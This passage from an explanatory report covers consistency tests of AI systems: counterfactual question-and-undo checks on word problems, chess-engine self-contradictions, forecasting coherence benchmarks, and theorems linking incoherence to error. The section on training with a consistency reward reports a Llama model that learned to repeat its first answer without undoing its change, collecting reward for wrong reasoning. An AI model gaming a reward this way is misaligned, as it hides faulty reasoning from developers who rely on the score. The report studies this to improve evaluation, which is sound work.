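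On GSM8K, some of the inconsistency may not come from wrong answers. In another example, a woman has 62 toys, of which 31 are blocks, 8 are stuffed animals, 9 are rings and the rest are balls. Phi-4 correctly answered that there were 14 balls. It then changed the total to 70 and correctly answered 22. To undo this change, it restored the total to 62 but also reduced the number of stuffed animals to 6, and answered 16. It failed the test because the first and third answers differ, but all three are correct for the numbers it used. One of the Qwen models failed in the same way on a sunscreen problem when it restored the original dose but doubled the size of the bottles.

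The model writes the second and third questions itself, so a failure shows only that it either answered wrongly or did not restore the original question. Lin and colleagues count failing to restore the question as a failure of causal reasoning too, since the model could not undo its own intervention. An evaluator who wants to know whether the answers are wrong needs to write the changes to the question, or at least check that the third question matches the first. Lin and colleagues also compared the answers as text, so the same number written in two ways could count as a mismatch.

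### How close this is to reversibility

Double counterfactual consistency changes one detail of a question and then changes it back. The test is closer to composition than to reversibility, which involves setting two different variables. The second change replaces the first, so the third question only supposes that the detail had its original value. By composition, that supposition changes nothing.

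In the interest-rate example, the economist tells the adviser that the bank raised its rate and asks whether the economy lost jobs. The adviser answers, then says whether the economy would have lost jobs if the bank had left its rate alone, and finally whether it would have lost them if the bank had raised its rate after all. The adviser passes the test if the third answer matches the first. The economist wants to know the second answer, but the adviser can pass whatever that answer is.

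Lin and colleagues argue that the second answer is checked indirectly, because a correct third answer depends on it. In their own example, however, Phi-4 did not use the second answer. To find the number of OLED televisions after the promotion was cancelled, it repeated its first calculation with the original problem's fractions, a quarter and an eighth. An image generator that undoes a change cannot do this, because it has only the altered image and the values of the causes. Changing back is therefore a harder test for an image generator than for a language model that still has the original question.

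To test the second answer, the evaluator has to compare it with other counterfactual answers, for instance by using the composition check on borrowing and jobs.

Another test is whether two changes lead to the same conclusion when applied one after the other and when applied together. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *An Explicit World Model Based on Data-First Ontology*, using 1,250 questions about medicine, credit, supply chains, regulation and pricing. GPT-4o's conclusions matched 45% of the time when it worked alone, and 94% of the time when a database that Li and colleagues had built applied the changes and evaluated the rules. This is weak evidence about language models, because Li and colleagues were testing their own product, call the result preliminary, and do not give the full prompts or scoring rules. The high score with the database is unsurprising, because both ways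 of applying the changes lead to the same stored facts, and fixed rules applied to the same facts produce the same conclusion, whether or not the rules are right.

### Resampling until the answers agree

Double counterfactual consistency can also serve as a filter. The model goes through the three steps, and if its first and third answers differ, it starts again. Across Lin and colleagues' experiments, reaching agreement took a mean of 3.97 attempts. Each attempt contains three answers, so the model produces about twelve answers for every one it returns.

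Lin and colleagues tried the filter on two altered sets of the standard word problems. One set added irrelevant information, and the other added a condition that changed the reasoning. The filter substantially improved accuracy on both sets for most models, but not for the Qwen models on the problems with irrelevant information. The worked examples in the prompt seemed to disrupt the Qwen models' usual reasoning, and the filter helped them too when the prompt contained only instructions.

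On program questions that replaced a piece of text with random characters, the filter helped the Llama models but made the others worse. These questions already contain a supposition, and the models may have had trouble adding another and then removing it. On the original GSM8K problems, the filter added little or nothing to the benefit of worked examples.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from counterfactual consistency. Lin and colleagues compared the filter only with asking the question directly and with adding two worked examples to the prompt. They did not compare it with a majority vote over a similar number of ordinary answers, so some of the gain may have come from giving the model more attempts and discarding its least stable answers.

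### Rewarding agreement in training

Lin and colleagues also used consistency as a reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded outputs more likely. They gave each model a batch of test questions without the correct answers, had it produce 32 attempts per question, and rewarded those in which the first and third answers agreed. On the altered word problems, this training produced slightly larger gains than the filter did.

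But the model can earn the reward by just repeating its first answer, which is still available at the third step because all three steps are part of one continuous text. Lin and colleagues found that stopping the training early was essential to prevent this.

One small Llama model was trained for longer to test the effect. One of its problems states that Sherry is 25, Sydney is twice as old, and Randolph is five years older than Sydney. Randolph reveals his age only if he is at least 63 years older than Sydney. Otherwise the solver should take his age to be 0, so the correct answer is 0. The model calculated that Randolph is 55, wrote that 55 is at least 63, and answered 55. It then changed the rule so that Randolph would give a random number if he did not meet the condition, and answered that his age could not be determined. In the third step, it repeated the changed rule instead of undoing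 it, and answered 55 again.

The model earned the reward because the first and last answers matched, even though the first answer was wrong and the third question wasn't the original one. Sound reasoning would earn the same reward, so to decide when to stop training, a developer needs some questions with known answers or has to read the model's reasoning.

The shortcut is harder to take if the three steps run in separate sessions and each step receives only the answer from the one before, because the model can't look up its first answer when it gives the third. Lin and colleagues recommend this only when shortcuts are a serious concern, since it needs more computation and complicates training. Separate sessions also don't catch a model that makes the same mistake every time. If the model restores the question correctly, the first and third questions are the same, so it will repeat its mistake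 and pass.

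## Consistency tests of chess engines and forecasters

If the economist asks an AI adviser to forecast unemployment in 2036, the answer will be as hard to check as a counterfactual one until then. But researchers can eventually check forecasts against outcomes, which lets them compare consistency with accuracy. This is partly why forecasts have the largest body of consistency tests.

### AI forecasters and human experts in late 2026

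The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on the questions that researchers have been able to score. The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. An earlier report from the Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, ranked GPT-4.5 first among language models, with a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. It projected that AI would draw level in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values ranged from 0.14 to 0.41, meaning that if a system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce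 a gap at least as large as the observed one 14% to 41% of the time, depending on the system. The results are therefore consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a small remaining human lead.

The human forecasts in this comparison all date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems have kept improving since then, while the human forecasts are a snapshot. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Another objection is that the questions from prediction markets come with the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found 442 forecasters that did worse than the price and none that demonstrably beat it, after correcting for the number of forecasters tested. The superforecasters' median forecast did not beat it either.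 Parity on these questions may therefore be due in large part to the market price, which any forecaster could copy.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the dated baseline by giving humans and bots the same new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question that summer, a lead far too small to rule out chance (p = 0.935). The humans had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so most bots are much weaker than the best ones.

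De Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says he now thinks they are close. He has been working with an AI forecasting company. On 20 August 2026, a bot led the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to humans and bots. One improvement he lists is that AI forecasters "now understand probabilities add to 100%". Consistency tests can check that claim directly, and can also be applied to forecasts for 2036, which no contest can score yet.

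### Chess engines that rate the same position differently

Chess engines overtook human chess experts long before forecasting systems came close to human forecasters. People can see that a good engine wins its games, but no human can tell whether its rating of a particular position is right. The rating estimates how the game would end if both sides played as well as possible, a hypothetical outcome that nobody observes.

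Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human. It rates each position between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw. They used four checks that an amateur could understand:

- Mirroring: give White Black's setup and Black White's, and leave everything else the same. The player in the equivalent position should get the same rating.
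- Board transformations: rotate or reflect a board that has no pawns and no possibility of castling. Pawns and castling are the only things that give the board a direction, so the rating should not change.
- Forced moves: find a position with only one legal move. Playing it involves no choice, so the chances before and after it should be equal.
- Recommended moves: play the move that the engine itself considers best. Its estimate of the outcome should stay about the same.

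The last rule is not quite strict, because uncertainty shrinks as a game goes on and the rating can drift a little. Fluri and colleagues therefore did not count small differences as failures. The table gives the share of positions in which two ratings differed by more than a given amount:

| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
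| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

If a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, a difference of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points of expected score. Contradictions of that size appeared in about 180 of the 200,000 transformed positions. The first row is not directly comparable with the others because its positions were random arrangements of a few pieces, while the others came from a database of real games. Each of its results is also the largest difference found among seven rotations and reflections.

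Rare failures can still decide games. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to deliver checkmate. An opponent who found the checkmate would have won against an engine that normally beats everyone.

An engine searches through possible continuations before it rates a position. A longer search makes it stronger and more consistent, but the improvement is slow. When Fluri and colleagues had Leela search eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. The relationship between search and failures was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. If that trend continued, cutting failures to a tenth would take roughly 13 to 80 times as much searching.

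They also tried looking for failures more cleverly. A genetic algorithm starts from random positions, keeps those on which the engine contradicts itself most, and alters them to produce the next batch. The table compares this guided search with random sampling on board transformations, with Leela searching four times as many positions as in the main test:

| Method | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
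|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 15.0% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Guided search, run 1 | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| Guided search, run 2 | 8.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Guided search, run 3 | 8.5% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

Guided search found fewer small contradictions than random sampling but many more large ones. One run found a difference above 1, which random sampling never did at this search depth. Random sampling estimates how often an engine contradicts itself on a given kind of position. Guided search can't be used to estimate this frequency, because the algorithm selects positions for their failures, but it gives a better idea of how bad the worst failures are. An evaluator of an AI adviser needs both methods, since an adviser that is nearly always consistent may still fail badly on an important question.

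Stockfish, another superhuman engine, searches differently and can rate positions either with a neural network or with rules that human experts wrote. Most of its paired ratings differed by no more than 0.25, but Fluri and colleagues again found failures on all four checks. Although they converted its ratings to Leela's range, technical differences still rule out a direct comparison of the two engines' consistency.

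### Forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In the same paper, Fluri and colleagues tested two language models that were current in 2023, when such models were poor forecasters. They wrote or collected 380 questions and varied them to produce 1,220. For each check, they scored the size of a contradiction from 0 to 1 and called a score above 0.2 a strong violation.

| Check | What must hold | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
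|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Four wordings of a question get the same answer | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, do so over five forecast years | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

One set of monotonicity questions was about the men's 100-metre world record in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. A record time can only fall, however fast future sprinters are. This check is scored by comparing the order of the forecasts with the order of the years. One pair of neighbouring years in the wrong order scores only 0.05, so a strong violation means that the forecasts were badly out of order.

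GPT-4 was far more consistent than GPT-3.5 except on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues took this as a sign that complicated checks may keep exposing failures after models learn to pass simple ones. But the high failure rate for Bayes' rule may reflect a stricter standard as well as a harder task. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 reaches the threshold, whereas the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 20 percentage points more or less than 100% to reach it.

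Changes in wording explain much more of the inconsistency than randomness does. Fluri and colleagues repeated the same question four times instead of wording it four ways, and found that variation between runs could account for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions from real criminal records. In 78 of 1,560 cases (5%), it refused bail for the actual record but granted it for a worse one.

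### Ten checks compared with accuracy

Fluri and colleagues showed that language models contradict themselves, but not whether the contradictions reveal anything about accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this with questions whose outcomes were already known to the researchers but lay beyond the models' training data. They needed thousands of linked questions, too many to write by hand, so they automated the work:

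1. Collect basic questions with known outcomes. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and used 1,000 that a language model had generated from news articles. Events in the news have mostly happened, which would make "yes" the usual answer. To offset this, the model also changed details, for example by turning a question about India's winter harvest into questions about harvests in Pakistan, Turkey and Iran. A second model with internet access checked the outcomes, with an error rate below 5%.
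2. Combine the questions into groups. A language model wrote the negations, conditional questions and other variants. It also scored 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each check. Otherwise a forecaster might have to say what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%.
3. Verify the logic. Another call to a language model rejected groups that did not have the intended structure, such as a "negation" whose conditions were not the exact opposite of the original's.
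4. Ask the forecaster each question separately, and measure how far the answers in each group contradict one another.

A faulty group that passes the third step counts as a contradiction by the forecaster, so some of the measured inconsistency may come from the questions.

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's early reasoning models, some of them with and without instructions to reason step by step. For each of the ten checks, they calculated the correlation between a forecaster's average violation and its Brier score. A correlation near 1 means that the most inconsistent forecasters were also the least accurate. They left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, because including very bad ones would have made the correlations look stronger. The table uses their arbitrage measure:

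| Check | What must hold | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | P(A and B) is no larger than P(A) or P(B), and no smaller than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is no smaller than P(A) or P(B), and no larger than P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
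| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
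| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks predicted accuracy best on both sets of questions. Negation, the most obvious check, correlated fairly strongly with accuracy on one set and negatively on the other, so you can't infer much about a forecaster's accuracy from that score alone.

Forecasters that stay close to 50% may explain part of this pattern. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase, expected-evidence, consequence, "and", "or" and "and–or" checks. It fails only the remaining three. It fails the conditional check, for example, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. On the news questions, those three checks had the three highest correlations. A forecaster that stays close to 50% gains little accuracy but avoids most contradictions, so only checks that this strategy fails can detect it.

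The correlations also depend on how violations are measured. Under the frequentist measure, the correlation for expected evidence on the site questions rises from 0.20 to 0.77, and the one for "but" rises from 0.20 to 0.67. The overall correlations also rise, to 0.85 on the site questions and 0.66 on the news questions. These numbers are uncertain because there are so few forecasters. With sixteen, for instance, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 about one time in twenty. With ten checks, two datasets and two measures, we should expect some high correlations by chance. The conditional check is more convincing than the others because its correlation was at least 0.69 in all four combinations of dataset and measure.

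Better models may be better at everything, including consistency and forecasting. Paleka and colleagues raise this possibility and compare their results with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The error rate on its college-level questions correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 for the site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The ten checks together had slightly higher correlations under the arbitrage measure, at 0.62 and 0.49, and the conditional check had much higher ones. So consistency seems to provide some information about forecasting that a general exam does not, but general ability probably accounts for much of the overall correlation. An evaluator who already knows which of two models is stronger would learn less from the checks than the correlations suggest.

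Even the reasoning models of the time often broke the rules. The next table gives the share of question groups on which o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, committed a violation. An inconsistency counts as a violation if it is worse than roughly a 50% forecast for an event and a 60% forecast for its opposite. The last column is for GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, on a separate set of questions about events up to 2028.

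| Check | o1-mini, forecasting sites | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o, questions about 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| And | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| And–or | 65% | 57% | 46% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% | 65% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 35% |

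The "consequence" and "and" rules allow a range of answers, so even careless guesses often satisfy them, whereas an answer can break a rule with an equals sign by being too high or too low. The low failure rates for "consequence" and "and" therefore do not show that the models understood these relations especially well. GPT-4 failed the negation check only 10.9% of the time in the earlier tests, but Fluri and colleagues counted only misses of more than 20 percentage points. The newer threshold is about 10 points for probabilities near 50%, so the higher failure rate does not show that models had become worse.

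The questions about 2028 are the closest of these to the economist's problem, because nobody can check the answers yet. One asks whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three years running, and another asks whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. Paleka and colleagues generated 900 such questions and combined them into 3,000 groups. Ordinary benchmarks lose their value if a model sees the answers in training, but the answers to these questions aren't known yet. A developer could still train a model to be consistent on them, so Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping some questions secret in future versions.

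GPT-4o's results on this set show that it contradicted itself about 2028, but they don't show how accurate its forecasts were. The correlations between consistency and accuracy come from questions that resolved within a few months in 2024. Paleka and colleagues hypothesise that these correlations extend to longer horizons and stronger forecasters, but nobody can confirm this for the 2028 questions until their outcomes are known.

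### Fifteen models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar ran a larger and more controlled test on much newer models, among them Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They collected 365,100 answers from 15 models about stock returns. In the basic version, a model is given a stock's daily returns over the past 60 trading days, without the company's name, and forecasts the next day's return. Possible returns are divided into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise, where "large" means at least about one standard deviation. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "a small fall or a small rise". The model gives a probability for each event in a separate session, without access to its other answers.

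This design has two advantages over groups of two to four questions. Simple arithmetic determines how the events are related, so no language model has to write or verify the logic. The linear program for finding Dutch books also uses all 14 answers at once, so it finds any contradiction among them.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most coherent of the 15. A bettor could guarantee an average profit of 0.0021 per unit staked against it, so its answers would have to change by about 0.2 percentage points on average to become coherent. The profit reached 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 combinations of stock and date. In one of these, the model assigned 40.00% to a small fall and 38.33% to a small rise, but 81.67% to "one or the other" instead of the sum, 78.33%. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent. The average guaranteed profit against it was 0.1994, so its answers would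 have to change by about 20 percentage points on average.

Incoherence thus varied by a factor of about 100, while the models' Brier scores all fell between 0.197 and 0.216. The two measures still ranked the models very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence also distinguished models more reliably, since 101 of the 105 pairs differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in Brier score. Outcomes involve a lot of luck, so a good forecast for one day can easily turn out badly. A contradiction doesn't depend on the outcome, so an evaluator needs fewer questions to measure incoherence than accuracy.

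The correlation of 0.91 between consistency and accuracy may not hold for other forecasting tasks. Daily stock returns are very hard to predict, and a model can do well on this task just by turning the 60 displayed returns into sensible frequencies, which would make its answers both coherent and accurate. Forecasting an election or the effects of an interest-rate rise requires knowledge that a model could get wrong without contradicting itself. Some of the models may also have seen the actual returns in training, which could have improved their Brier scores. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning settings, so the ranking partly reflects how companies choose to run their models.

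### How the questions affect coherence

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions, using only GPT-OSS-120B. They first asked about events that link two stocks, such as "stock A has a small rise and stock B has a large fall". Adding questions about all 16 such events to the questions about each stock increased the average profit by 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the basic test.

A larger set of questions can expose more contradictions just by being larger, so they also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the events were linked. Every set contained the four ranges for stock A. A linked set added one range of stock A combined with each of the four ranges of stock B. These four probabilities must add up to the probability of that range for stock A. A dispersed set combined each range of stock A with a different range of stock B, so no such sum applied.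 The average profit was higher for the linked sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and by 0.0021 in a similar comparison for two days. Evaluators who want to find errors should therefore choose questions whose answers must fit together exactly, not just ask more questions.

Irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person asking, for example that they had drunk coffee that morning, that their phone battery was at 70%, or that they felt optimistic. Most of the notes made the answers significantly less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. In one of the worst, the person admitted to knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. This note probably drew every answer towards 70%, so that the probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to more than 100%.

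A person's optimism could be based on real information about the stock, but that would not justify contradictory forecasts from the model. If the model uses the information to raise its probability of a rise, it should lower its probability of a fall by the same amount.

Useful-looking additions did not always help either:

| Addition to the question | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| How often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
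| Instructions to count the past returns in each range and adjust from there | Much higher |
| The company's name | Slightly higher |
| The company's name and a recent headline | Much higher |

The first two rows are puzzling because the instructions require the model to work out the same figures that the first version supplies. Perhaps the model miscounted, or adjusted the counts differently in each session. Headlines allow even more variation, because the model has to judge their importance again for every question.

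Asking all 14 questions at once eliminated almost all the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped. But putting two loosely related events in one question made the answers less coherent, so asking questions together apparently helps only when it is clear how the answers should fit.

Finally, Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years after the date of the data. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, three to four times the figure for the next day. This increase may not mean that models become less coherent about the distant future, since the profit did not grow between two years and ten. The long-range questions were also wordier and told the model to assume that the company would still be on the stock market. Given how sensitive the model was to a remark about coffee,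 the wording could explain the whole increase. The experiment does show that an evaluator can measure coherence about 2035 as precisely as coherence about tomorrow.

### Why Prophet Arena finds almost no inconsistency

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, came to a very different conclusion. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes live questions from a prediction market, and they describe most models' logical consistency as "already reliable and largely mature". They used two scores:

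- Nested outcomes: if bitcoin ends the year above $220,000, it also ends it above $200,000, so the first outcome cannot be more probable than the second. The score is the share of neighbouring outcomes in the right order.
- Exclusive outcomes: only one team can win a championship, so the teams' probabilities must add up to 100%, give or take a small tolerance. The score is the share of events for which they do.

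The models, which date from 2024 and 2025, scored between 0.993 and 0.996 on exclusive outcomes and between 0.901 and 0.999 on nested ones. They include GPT-4o, which broke Paleka and colleagues' negation rule on 49% of the questions about 2028, so the difference in results must come mostly from the tests.

| Test | How the model receives the questions | Relations tested | What counts as a failure |
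|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues | One at a time | Ten rules, three with conditional probabilities | A violation above a fixed threshold |
| Andrews and Sarkar | One at a time in the basic version | Everything that 14 related events imply | Any contradiction, according to its size |
| Yang and colleagues | All outcomes of an event together, with news and market prices | Order of nested outcomes and sum of exclusive ones | Two outcomes in the wrong order, or a sum outside the tolerance |

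The most important difference is probably that Prophet Arena asks for all the outcomes together. Before a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal, for example, GPT-4o gave Madrid 70%, a draw 20% and Al Hilal 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 79%, 13% and 8%. Both sets add up to exactly 100%, which is easy for a model that writes the three numbers together. Andrews and Sarkar found the same thing when they asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once. Paleka and colleagues' forecasters could not see the other questions in the group, so they did not have this advantage.

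The market prices may also help explain the models' coherence. Traders can profit from contradictions between prices, so prices tend to be roughly coherent, and a model that stays close to them will be too. But prices cannot be the whole explanation, because before the football match they were about 74%, 15% and 14%, which adds up to 103%, and both models corrected the excess.

The rules are also easier to satisfy. Neither score involves conditional probabilities, whereas GPT-4o failed the conditional and double conditional checks more often than any others, on roughly two-thirds of the groups about 2028. The nested score accepts equal probabilities and ignores the size of the gaps, so a model that gives every bitcoin price the same chance passes. Even so, Grok-3-Mini scored only 0.901, so on average about one neighbouring pair in ten was in the wrong order, although the model could see both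 outcomes.

De Neufville's remark about probabilities adding to 100% is right for models that are given all the outcomes, but the separate-session tests show that it does not hold for every way of asking. Prophet Arena's result is the relevant one for a trader who requests a full list of probabilities, while Andrews and Sarkar's basic test is closer to the situation of the economist who asks one question today and a related one next week. The economist should check the adviser in separate conversations, because an adviser that gets all the questions in one message can make its answers agree, and the check will then reveal much less about how it would have answered each question alone.

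Good consistency scores on Prophet Arena also did not guarantee accurate forecasts. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score for exclusive outcomes, 0.996, but its Brier score of 0.303 was the worst of the 23 models and worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by answering 50% every time.

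## How much error inconsistency can reveal

A contradiction proves that some answers are wrong, and its size sets a minimum for how wrong they are. The actual error can be many times larger. It can also be large when there is no contradiction, because an adviser may base every answer on the same mistaken view of the economy.

### The minimum error behind a contradiction

Suppose an adviser gives a probability of 0.7 that the economy will lose jobs and, when asked separately, 0.5 that it will not. The true probability of job losses is 0.1, so the right answers are 0.1 and 0.9. Adding up the squared differences gives the adviser's squared error:

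(0.7 − 0.1)² + (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

The evaluator does not know the true probability but knows that the right answers add up to 1. The closest such pair to the adviser's answers is 0.6 and 0.4, at a squared distance of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The right answers cannot be closer than that, so the adviser's squared error must be at least 0.02.

Replacing the adviser's answers with 0.6 and 0.4 is also a safe improvement. It lowers the squared error from 0.52 to 0.50. The error measured against the actual outcome also falls, from 0.34 to 0.32 if the economy loses jobs and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it does not. But the correction removes only about 4% of the original error of 0.52.

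Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove the general result. They start from a fact that they credit to de Finetti. Each possible case makes some statements true and others false, which gives a list of ones and zeros. A set of probabilities is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of such lists. The coherent sets therefore form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. Let x be the stated probabilities, π the nearest coherent set and y any coherent set. Then

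|y − π|² ≤ |y − x|² − |π − x|²,

where |a − b|² is the sum of the squared differences between two lists. Both the true probabilities and the actual outcomes can take the place of y. Moving to π therefore never makes the squared error worse, and it always reduces the error by at least the squared distance moved.

Sometimes the gain is larger. Predd and colleagues consider a forecaster who gives 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to a second event that must happen if the first does. The first might be the loss of a million jobs and the second the loss of half a million. The nearest coherent answers are 0.75 for both. Switching to these answers reduces the squared error by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.48 if only the second happens.

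The result also covers counterfactual answers, because it doesn't require anyone to observe which case is real. The adviser's earlier answers about the coming year were 0.7 for job losses with a rate rise, 0.4 for job losses without one, and 0.2 for job losses that would happen with a rise but not without one. Their squared distance from the coherent region is 0.0033. If the toy model is right, the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, and the squared error is 0.09, so the contradiction again reveals less than 4% of the error.

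The guarantee applies to the total error, not to the error in each answer. In the last example, the correction raises the second answer from 0.4 to about 0.433, which is further from the true value of 0.2.

Moving answers to the nearest permitted ones is only guaranteed not to increase the error when the set of permitted answers is convex. Suppose an evaluator knows that two events are independent, so the probability of both must be the product of their individual probabilities. An adviser gives 0.5 to each event and 0.5 to both occurring. The nearest answers that obey the product rule, which does not define a convex set, are about 0.59, 0.59 and 0.35. If the true probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, this correction raises the squared error from 0.56 to 0.59. The distance to the nearest permitted answers is still a lower bound on the error, because the true answers are among those permitted.

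For the most coherent models, the guaranteed gain is tiny. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, a set of answers with GPT-OSS-120B's average profit, 0.0021 per unit staked, can be made coherent without changing any answer by more than that amount. The correction can therefore guarantee a Brier score improvement of at most 0.0021², or about 0.000004. The models they tested had Brier scores of around 0.2. Much of that comes from chance that no forecaster could avoid, but checking coherence can't show how much.

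Predd and colleagues extend the result from squared error to every continuous "proper" scoring rule. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Absolute error, unlike squared error, is not proper, because someone who believes 0.6 expects an error of 0.48 from saying 0.6 and only 0.47 from saying 0.65. Under any continuous proper rule, every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that scores better in every possible case. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) obtains such results under weaker conditions.

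The second half of the theorem is that no rival beats a coherent set of probabilities in every possible case. If an adviser's answers are coherent, any change to them would make the score worse in at least one case, so the evaluator needs information about the world to justify a change.

### An adviser with one wrong causal model

Suppose an adviser believes that inflation reduces borrowing and that the bank's rate has nothing to do with it. It shares the toy model's equations for R and J but has a different one for B:

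- B = 0 if I = 1, S = 0 and T = 1; otherwise B = 1. High inflation cuts borrowing when budgets are tight, unless a slump abroad brings prices down.

All three conditions held in the economist's year, so the adviser concludes that borrowing would have fallen and the economy would have lost jobs even if the bank had not changed its rate. But in the toy model, the economy would have kept those jobs.

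Effectiveness leaves 27 questions about R, B and J open for that year, and this adviser answers 23 of them correctly. The four wrong answers are all about a year without a rate rise. In three of them, the adviser says that borrowing would have fallen, whether jobs are left to take their course, saved or lost. The fourth answers the economist's own question.

No consistency check finds these errors. The axioms are sound, so answers computed from any causal model without loops obey all of them, whether or not the model describes the real economy. Asking more questions doesn't help either, because the adviser computes each new answer from the same equations.

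No stricter rule of logic could reject this adviser's answers, because the completeness theorems show that any set of answers that satisfies all the axioms is exactly right in some causal model. A rule that did reject them would also reject the correct answers in an economy where inflation really does reduce borrowing, so it would be a claim about the economy.

Andrews makes the same argument about axioms of rational choice. One of his examples is Afriat's theorem, which concerns a shopper who buys different bundles of goods as prices and budgets change. The shopper's choices satisfy a certain consistency condition if and only if they maximise some utility function, a score for how much the shopper wants each bundle. An AI shopping assistant that satisfies the condition therefore passes every test of this kind of rationality that its recorded choices allow. But it might be maximising anything,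 since an assistant that always bought as much sugar as the budget allowed would also pass.

Beliefs are just as unrestricted. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

Andrews's conclusion applies only to the answers already collected. A new question may still expose an adviser that has no settled view and improvises each reply. For example, the evaluator might ask a third question about borrowing and get an answer that fits neither of the first two. A new question won't expose an adviser that works from one model.

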